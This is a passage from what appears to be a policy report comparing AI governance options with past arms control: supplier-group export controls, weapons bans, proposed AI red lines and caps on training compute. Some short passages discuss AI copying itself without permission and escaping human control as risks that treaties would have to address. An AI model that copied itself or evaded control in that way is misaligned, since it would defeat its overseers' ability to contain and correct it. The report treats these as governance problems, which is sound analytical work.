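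CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so penalties were left to national governments. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine over its sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union and tightened its export law, and the US Congress banned the company's products for three years. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is unclear how much damage the sale did.

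### Delay more than prevention

The effect of supplier groups is hard to measure because a sale that nobody attempts leaves no record. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared how long nuclear weapons projects had taken. All seven countries that launched dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they needed about 17 years. The slowdown roughly coincides with the first shared controls on nuclear exports, but Hymans attributes it mainly to poor management of the later projects.

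Matthew Kroenig tested the effect of foreign supply more directly in a 2009 statistical study. He found that countries that received sensitive nuclear help, such as weapon designs or enrichment plants, were more likely to acquire the bomb. This suggests that withholding such help makes acquisition less likely, although suppliers may have favored countries that were already trying hard to build a bomb. R. Scott Kemp, however, concluded from a 2014 history of uranium centrifuges that countries could develop simple ones with small teams and little foreign help. None of these studies isolates the effect of a supplier group. They best fit the view that controls can delay a determined state but often cannot stop it.

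Supplier groups seem to do best when there are few suppliers, when members agree on whom to deny, and when the item is a physical object that officials can describe on a list. The Australia Group benefits from like-minded members. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) finds that the group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other groups. But the chemical and biotechnology industries have spread to more countries, which makes the group's controls easier to avoid. Brockmann also notes that controls are hard to write for a technology whose technical features are still changing.

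A list can also omit important items. In the early 1990s the nuclear suppliers learned that Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make listed equipment. They responded by adding a second list for dual-use goods and later "catch-all" controls, which let governments block the export of an unlisted item they suspect is for a weapons program.

### Why excluded states see a cartel

Supplier groups meet in private, admit only countries that the existing members accept, and write rules that affect everyone else. According to Brockmann, the Australia Group has tried to correct its image as a secret, exclusive and "cartel-like" body. During the negotiations on a chemical weapons ban, non-aligned states argued that the group's controls would be incompatible with the treaty's promises on trade. Since 2021, the UN General Assembly has adopted three resolutions on access to technology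 for peaceful uses, all proposed by China. Many governments read them as criticism of the supplier groups, and every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained.

The complaint about who makes the rules is stronger than the complaint about lost trade. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have refused exports to few NPT members, and almost all their refusals concerned states with nuclear programs outside IAEA inspection, according to the group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). That is the group's own account, but goods that require a license can still be exported. EU governments authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

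In 2008 the NSG made the charge of favoritism harder to answer by exempting India from its own export rule. In 1992 its members had agreed to supply new nuclear equipment to countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers only if those countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The members granted the exemption under strong American pressure. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors and said it would continue its moratorium on testing.

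The exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also suggested that a country with a powerful ally could get around a general rule. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China then built more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that a contract from before it joined the NSG covered them, and other members could only object. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned down membership applications from both India and Pakistan because they are outside the NPT.

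### What consensus has done to Wassenaar

Russia has blocked additions to Wassenaar's lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The group's members still agree on small updates, but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states have adopted the blocked controls on their own.

In 2025, the EU's dual-use control list included for the first time items that the supplier groups had not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These items included quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The next update took effect on November 20, 2026, as AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) notes. It added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

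Wassenaar therefore remains useful as a place where experts can work out what to control. But if each government then adopts its own version at its own pace, buyers can buy from the country with the weakest rules, which is the problem supplier groups exist to solve.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

AI chips and the machines that make them are well suited to control by a supplier group because they are physical products with measurable performance, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Most leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A handful of governments could therefore control most of the supply.

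The states that supply chipmaking equipment have so far coordinated through bilateral deals and American pressure. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. In 2023 it reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan to ban exports to China of the most advanced immersion lithography machines, a type one step behind ASML's best, and to require licenses for older models. But Just Security reports that the Netherlands did not require licenses for some older machines until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. The companies printed each layer of a chip in several steps, which let these machines make more advanced chips than they otherwise could.

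Governments also disagree about how far to go. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 240 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' exports. The Dutch government believes this would infringe its sovereignty and worries about its relations with China. Chinese regulations from April 2026 could forbid companies operating in China to comply with such foreign rules, which might leave the Dutch equipment maker ASML unable to obey both the United States and China.

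American policy has also been unsteady. According to SIPRI, the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and in March 2025 it reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new US curbs on AI chips in November 2026. Allies will be reluctant to give up sales for security if Washington might later trade the restriction away.

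Even if the group coordinates well, denying China chips and tools gives it a strong reason to develop its own. If China eventually succeeds, there will be another supplier outside the group.

### Model weights and methods

Export controls work much less well for trained models than for chips. A company can send a model's weights abroad without shipping anything, and if it publishes them, governments have no individual sale to block. Training methods can spread through papers or when researchers change jobs. Supplier groups already control some software and technical knowledge, but a file transfer is far harder to detect than a missing machine.

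China is nevertheless trying to control AI models. In October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control catalog, including 23 in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defense. Exporting models with certain world-leading capabilities, or with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), could require permission.

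Neither test is easy to apply. A developer could stay below the size limit with 1.9 trillion parameters, and better training can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. A test based on capabilities avoids this problem, but governments would have to agree on how to measure capabilities.

The draft also has large gaps. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. These exceptions protect Chinese companies' foreign business but may mean the controls do little to limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

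In June 2026, Chan reports, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but it soon lifted the restriction. The American and Chinese measures were national decisions that did not require other suppliers to do the same.

### Whether rivals could share a group

Rival suppliers have worked together before. The United States and the Soviet Union attended the 1975 London meetings that created the NSG, along with Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. The United States was also using CoCom at the time to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. The two policies were compatible because the superpowers already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted other countries to get them. American chip controls against China therefore do not rule out a group in which both countries limit what third parties can get.

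The United States and China could share a similar interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from obtaining models that could help them make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. China's commerce ministry already gives "preventing misuse and abuse" as one reason for its draft controls. China has been in the NSG since 2004, and SIPRI suggests reviewing China's stalled applications to the other three groups.

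Commercial competition would make a joint AI group harder than the NSG. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, partly to win users abroad, and several American companies also release models openly. A group that restricted private sales but allowed these releases would accomplish little. A ban on releasing the most dangerous models would close that gap, but each government would worry about losing foreign users to the other. Each government could also block updates to the list, which would soon be out of date.

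Countries outside the group would have even more reason to see it as a cartel, since its two leading members would hold most of the world's frontier computing power. NSG members partly addressed this complaint by continuing to sell reactors to countries that accepted inspections. Members of an AI group could offer access to powerful models over the internet while keeping the weights at home, which would let them watch for misuse and cut off users. But customers would have to trust a foreign company with their data, and some might use their access to distill the models.

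## Bans and nonproliferation bargains

In a nonproliferation bargain like the NPT, some states keep what the others forgo, and the others get something in return. A country that accepts online access to an AI model instead of the model itself makes a similar trade.

A ban applies the same rule to every state. A ban on possession forbids states to make or keep a weapon, while a ban on use lets them keep it as long as they don't use it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they kept stockpiles. A ban on use is usually easier to monitor, because attacks leave victims, but a state can break it at any time with weapons it already owns. A ban on possession gives other states more warning, provided someone can find the weapons.

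### Four bans and how they fared

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological agents that have no peaceful justification. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had little left to give up. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its own program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

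Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program, later said he had assumed the Americans were running one too until he toured their former sites in December 1991. Inspections might therefore have exposed the program and also reassured some Soviet officials. Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001. The United States, its leading opponent, argued that inspections would miss secret weapons work while exposing biodefense and commercial secrets.

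The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans possession, but it has inspectors. They watched eight countries destroy just over 72,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons. The United States finished last, in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but investigators concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined.

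The 1995 blinding laser protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't forbid states from building or storing them. Some governments were close to having such weapons. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it canceled that year, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one that could injure eyes. No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since.

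Governments negotiated the laser protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. That rule later prevented a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets that can lie unexploded for years. In 2007 a group of frustrated states started separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. According to Wan and colleagues, these talks differed from the CCW in four ways: states had to commit to the goal before negotiating, the talks had a two-year deadline, states could decide by vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments.

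The resulting treaty bans possession as well as use, and Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories. By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never signed, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues say that the treaty has damaged the reputations of states that use the weapons. Even if it has, renewed opposition from allies such as Britain and Canada did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

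### What separated the bans

| Ban | Military value to leading powers | Line | Inspection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low, since nuclear weapons were a better deterrent | Depends on purpose | None | Large secret Soviet program |
| Chemical weapons | Limited against troops with masks and suits | Depends on purpose, but states could count stocks | Extensive | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria used gas |
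| Blinding lasers | Low, since armies had other weapons | Weapons designed to blind | None | No known regular use |
| Cluster munitions | High in a large ground war | Physical features of the weapon | None; members report on themselves | Members complied; major powers stayed out |

Whether states joined a ban depended mostly on the weapon's military value and whether they had substitutes for it. Nuclear powers could do without biological and chemical weapons, and armies had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Cluster munitions were harder to replace. Ukraine asked for them in 2023 partly because it was running short of ordinary artillery shells.

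States can still violate a ban on weapons of little military value to them. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, yet it built the largest biological weapons program in history. Its nuclear arsenal made it easier to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but the temptation to cheat remained when nobody could check compliance.

Inspection mattered less for blinding lasers, because a state had little to gain from using them and the injuries would have been noticeable. It mattered a great deal for chemical weapons, because governments wanted proof that their rivals' stockpiles were gone.

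Bans that depend on purpose are the hardest to enforce. The same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and the chlorine that cities use to purify water can also be used as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solved this problem by listing the most dangerous chemicals and sending inspectors to factories that handle them, but it could not take chlorine away from Syria.

### The argument for nonproliferation

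These cases bear on the most direct challenge to the argument for modest agreements. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that if AI could shift the balance of power between states, professional norms would be too weak and governments would loosen their national rules to avoid falling behind. International standards like those in aviation could still make civilian AI safer, but they would not stop a military race.

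For powerful military technologies, they find only one multilateral option with a strong precedent, which they call "NPT+". A small club of states keeps the technology, prevents others from getting it, and accepts norms about how its members use it. The excluded states receive some of the economic benefits, which for AI could mean access to models over the internet.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give several reasons why nonproliferation is easier to achieve than limits on everyone. Powerful states like a rule that preserves their lead, and they can sometimes impose it without the other side's consent, as the United States did with its chip controls. Tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than watching what a rival does at home. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

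They acknowledge that nonproliferation takes constant effort, because companies want to sell to excluded countries and great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends. More fundamentally, an NPT+ arrangement is enough only if the danger levels off within the club. Once the superpowers could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. If each advance in AI gives its owner a further edge, members will keep taking risks to get ahead, and there is little sign of leveling off so far.

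Their other main claim is that leading states have not, in any clear case they know of, limited their own development of an important military technology that had no substitute. They argue that the apparent exceptions are not real ones. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when ground-based missiles worked better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited systems that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States left it once the technology looked more promising.

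AI could also make limits harder to enforce. States usually deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, but a state that secretly built a sufficiently powerful AI might leave its rivals unable to retaliate.

### Testing the claims on past treaties

The claim that nonproliferation has a strong precedent depends heavily on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but US pressure also helped. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to stop work toward a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the Wassenaar Arrangement as very successful, but this overstates its record, because Russia has been blocking changes to the group's control lists since 2022.

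The taxonomy compares nonproliferation with other ways of restricting or controlling a technology. It has no category for hotlines or accident notices, so it cannot show that these lack a good precedent. But it does challenge the hope that such measures could be the foundation for governing military AI.

NPT+ is also less of an alternative to modest agreements than it first appears. It would be ambitious for other countries but fairly modest for the United States and China, since both would keep their most advanced systems.

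The claim about major powers fits most of the four bans. British analysts wrote at the time that biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent next to the hydrogen bomb, so their low value was not judged only in hindsight. The states that valued cluster munitions most refused to give them up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that their list of treaties contains no verified limit that would constrain major powers. But in the same list they describe the convention as having an "intrusive verification regime", and that regime applied to the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks. For the START I missile treaty, they list only satellites and other remote monitoring, although the treaty also let each side inspect the other's bases. Major powers have therefore accepted serious inspections, which leaves only the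 narrower claim about technologies without a substitute.

That claim is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any weapon a state gives up has some replacement. The Washington Naval Treaty is a possible counterexample, since battleships were the main measure of naval power in 1922, but it capped them rather than banning them.

### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues revive a third option from the first years of the nuclear age. In 1946 a group advising the US government, including Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed that an international authority control all the world's uranium and thorium, starting with the mines. It rejected a system in which countries ran their own nuclear plants and inspectors tried to tell peaceful work from weapons work. Violations would have been very clear under the proposal, because any mine outside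 the authority's control would be one, whatever its owner said it was for. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the UN.

An AI monopoly would put the computing power needed for the most advanced models under one international body. No state or company could own a computing center big enough to train such a model, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a particular training run was permitted. If the body had a large enough lead, rivals might not try to catch up.

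One state could take control of the body, or the body could abuse its power. To guard against this, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that each training run could require digital keys from several governments. The data centers could also be located where any major power could destroy them in an emergency.

A monopoly would need less intrusive inspections but far more trust, and it would be harder to create now than in 1946. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, and its government owned the whole program. Today private companies own most of the chips, and American and Chinese developers would have to hand over their most valuable assets. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that NPT+ looks the most feasible but that it is too early to know which approach is best. They recommend investing now in ways to track chips, which would help with any of the approaches.

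### Red lines for AI

Most proposals for AI bans take the form of "red lines", things that no state or company may do with AI or let an AI do. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a letter urging governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. According to the encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines*, the signatories did not commit to specific lines, but they suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and the use of AI in nuclear warfare.

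Leaving the red lines open made the letter easier to sign but postponed the hardest part, agreeing on what they should be. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). On November 23 Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). By early December the letter's deadline was less than a month away, and governments had not agreed on any global red lines.

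The proposals differ a great deal in how well they fit the pattern of past bans.

| Proposed ban | How clear is the line? | Could others see a breach? | What would leading states give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launching nuclear weapons | Clear, if it covers only the final decision | No | Little |
| AI designing biological weapons | Fairly clear, though some vaccine research looks similar | Rarely | Little, since the 1972 convention already bans the weapons |
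| AI copying itself without permission | Clear once it happens | Sometimes, but perhaps too late | Little |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Rarely | A great deal |
| Superintelligence | Very unclear until someone builds it | Perhaps, by watching large data centers | A great deal, if people could control it |

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is the closest match to the blinding laser protocol, because it is narrow and forbids something governments can do without. Like the 2024 pledge between Biden and Xi, though, it would probably change little.

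A red line can apply to how people use AI or, as with self-copying, to what an AI does even when nobody asks it to. A state can decide not to build a blinding laser, but a developer may not know that a model will copy itself until it does. A workable rule would therefore have to require precautions, such as testing models for this ability and keeping any that have it in a secure system. The ban would then depend on those tests, and governments have not agreed on how to test frontier models.

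### Talks on autonomous weapons

Of all proposed AI bans, a ban on autonomous weapons has the longest diplomatic history. Under a UN definition, such a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that banned blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

In November 2026 the members of the UN arms conference again failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will the members decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Swiss diplomat who chaired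 the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council again that he wanted talks on a binding treaty (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

A ban on autonomous weapons lacks two of the conditions that helped the laser ban. These weapons have high military value, because drones that find their own targets keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. The line between banned and permitted weapons is also hard to draw, since a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing how the weapon looks.

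Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states leave the CCW and copy the Oslo Process. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so a treaty would have many potential members. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that several recent arms treaties, including the one on cluster munitions, don't include the major powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize the weapons and stop its members from buying them, but it would do little to restrain the countries developing the most advanced ones.

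A narrower ban might do better, such as the one campaigners want on autonomous weapons that target people. It could leave armies free to use autonomous defenses against missiles and drones, much as the laser protocol left them free to use lasers that dazzle. Even so, a drone that can recognize trucks could probably be trained to recognize people.

### Calls to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first signatories.

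Chatham House, a British research institute, describes superintelligence as the key goal of US-Chinese competition because it promises an advantage that rivals could not match. Nothing else would substitute for it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' reading of history, major powers have never given up this kind of technology.

But that reasoning assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Governments gave up biological weapons partly because an epidemic could spread to their own side. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that no one could control superintelligence, they would see no military value in it, and each would have reason to forgo it as long as the other did too. The prospects for a ban therefore depend less on precedent than on whether leaders believe this. Many do not, and they may remain unconvinced until it is too late for a ban to help.

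Defining superintelligence is a further obstacle. Nobody can point to a superintelligence, as the Pentagon could point to a laser, and developers may not recognize one until after they have trained it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore limits computing power, which inspectors could measure. The word is also becoming less useful, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" so broadly that a ban on it would cover ordinary chatbots.

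### American opposition and the countries left out

Trump has ruled out anything close to a global ban. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, though accounts of his wording differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

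Opposition to robust regulation would rule out any strong agreement, even one between two countries, while opposition to globalist regulation is mainly a rejection of worldwide rules and institutions. Trump's behavior fits the second reading better. In the same speech, he said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. He met Xi later that day, and the two reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

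An American government that refuses limits on itself may still be quite willing to limit others through nonproliferation, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect. Washington already restricts chip sales to China.

The other countries may not accept that. At the November summit in Barbados where Guterres made his appeal, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, which a strict nonproliferation system might forbid. In September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. France was one of the five states that the NPT allowed to keep nuclear weapons, but if the AI club included only the United States and China, France would be among the countries that have to give something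 up.

Nuclear nonproliferation also had a clear test for which countries could keep their weapons. They had to have exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. AI has no comparable event for deciding which countries may keep an advanced capability, and by the time governments agreed on a test, several more countries might have passed it.

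## Numerical caps on capability

A numerical cap avoids the question of who may keep a capability, because every party may keep some of it, up to a limit. The parties have to settle how much instead. A workable cap needs:

- a unit that other states can count and that rises and falls with the danger
- a ratio between the parties' limits, even if it is one to one
- a way to do the counting
- terms for revising the limit and for leaving

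### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had all four. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons. The negotiators also agreed to weigh ships with their crew and ammunition but without fuel.

The negotiators disagreed most about the ratio. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60 percent, so the American delegation held out for that. Japan accepted in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

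The treaty stopped a battleship race, and the largest navies scrapped or canceled dozens of ships. But it limited only the size of each cruiser, not the number, and the navies were soon competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. In 1930 the three largest naval powers capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then designed torpedo boats below that weight and loaded them with heavy weapons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in 1934, killing most of its crew.

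No party could leave the 1922 treaty before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The exit terms gave the other navies some warning, which was useful because a battleship took years to build.

### Counting missiles and warheads

SALT I counted missile launchers because satellites could see them. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. American officials could accept the lower number partly because the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. By the mid-1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which put 1,650 warheads on launchers that counted as 550 under the cap. The Soviet Union did the same, and its number of long-range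 warheads more than doubled between 1972 and 1980.

The START treaty of 1991 therefore limited warheads as well as missiles and bombers. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the two sides exchanged detailed lists of their forces and let inspectors check the lists. Under New START, the 2010 successor, an inspector could pick a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. But it counted every bomber as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen or more, and it did not limit warheads in storage.

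The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty set a limit of zero on US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

The INF treaty banned land-based missiles within a certain range. It did not ban missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and it allowed some tests of those missiles from fixed launchers on land. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had exploited this exemption to develop a banned weapon, by testing a new missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had many missiles of this kind.

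New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

| Cap | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Total number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
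| SALT I | Missile launchers | Warheads on each missile |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads | Stored warheads, short-range weapons and most of a bomber's load |

Governments tend to shift their effort to whatever a cap leaves out. How much this matters depends on how well the substitute does the same job. A cruiser could not match a battleship, so the Washington treaty still limited naval power. Extra warheads on a missile were a much better substitute for extra missiles, which is one reason SALT I changed so little.

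### Proposals to cap training compute

Most proposals for AI would count the operations used to train a model. Models trained with more operations are usually more capable, and large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a compute threshold that would trigger oversight rather than a ban. Above it, national AI safety institutes would test a model during development, and auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would set the threshold. The earlier proposals reviewed in the paper start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations,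 a ten-thousandfold range.

This design restricts only the models that look dangerous, so it would burden developers less than a fixed cap. However, it relies on tests that cannot yet show a model is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. The recommended provisions also don't cover how a state could leave the agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. It would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth the size of the largest runs, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

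The restrictions could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto decisions made by the agreement's technical body.

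Applying the same limit to every training run would avoid an argument over ratios, but it would not make the United States and China equal. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could do many more permitted runs. A cap on each country's total compute would bring back the 1922 argument over ratios. China would probably resent a ratio based on current compute, as Japan resented its naval ratio, and the United States would be reluctant to accept equality.

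Finke focuses on how a compute cap should end. None of the treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement starting to catch up.

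The fixed period is easy to verify and has good precedents, including New START. But a government could end the cap simply by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Finke also warns that companies expecting the cap to end could spend the final months preparing to train much larger models.

### A constant limit gets looser

A limit on operations has the same weakness as a limit on launchers. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so each operation achieves more. They account for this with "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date.

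Suppose the limit stays at 10²⁴ operations while methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer at the limit can train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After two years, the figure is 9 × 10²⁴. To hold effective compute constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

The superintelligence proposal uses this threefold rate, but it may be too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate was between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave a still higher estimate for developers matching a level of capability that others had already reached.

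| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years | After five years | Yearly cut needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 32 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | About 310 million times | 98% |

On Epoch AI's best guess, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall within two years to 10²² FLOP, the level at which the superintelligence proposal now begins monitoring. An annual review would be too slow, because developers could gain almost a factor of ten between meetings.

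These rates come from a period when developers were also using more compute each year, so a cap might lower them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from a few changes that help more at larger scales. For example, switching from an older design to the transformer, which most current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small experiments and 26 in experiments about 30 times larger. Developers who could not scale up might miss some of these gains. But the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, and Epoch AI thinks better data has also contributed a great deal. A cap would give companies a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, through both better algorithms and better data.

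Recent progress may also have been faster than the older estimates suggest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models have improved at text prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. This figure combines the effects of more compute and better methods, so it does not give a new efficiency rate, but it suggests that negotiators should not base a schedule of cuts on a historical average.

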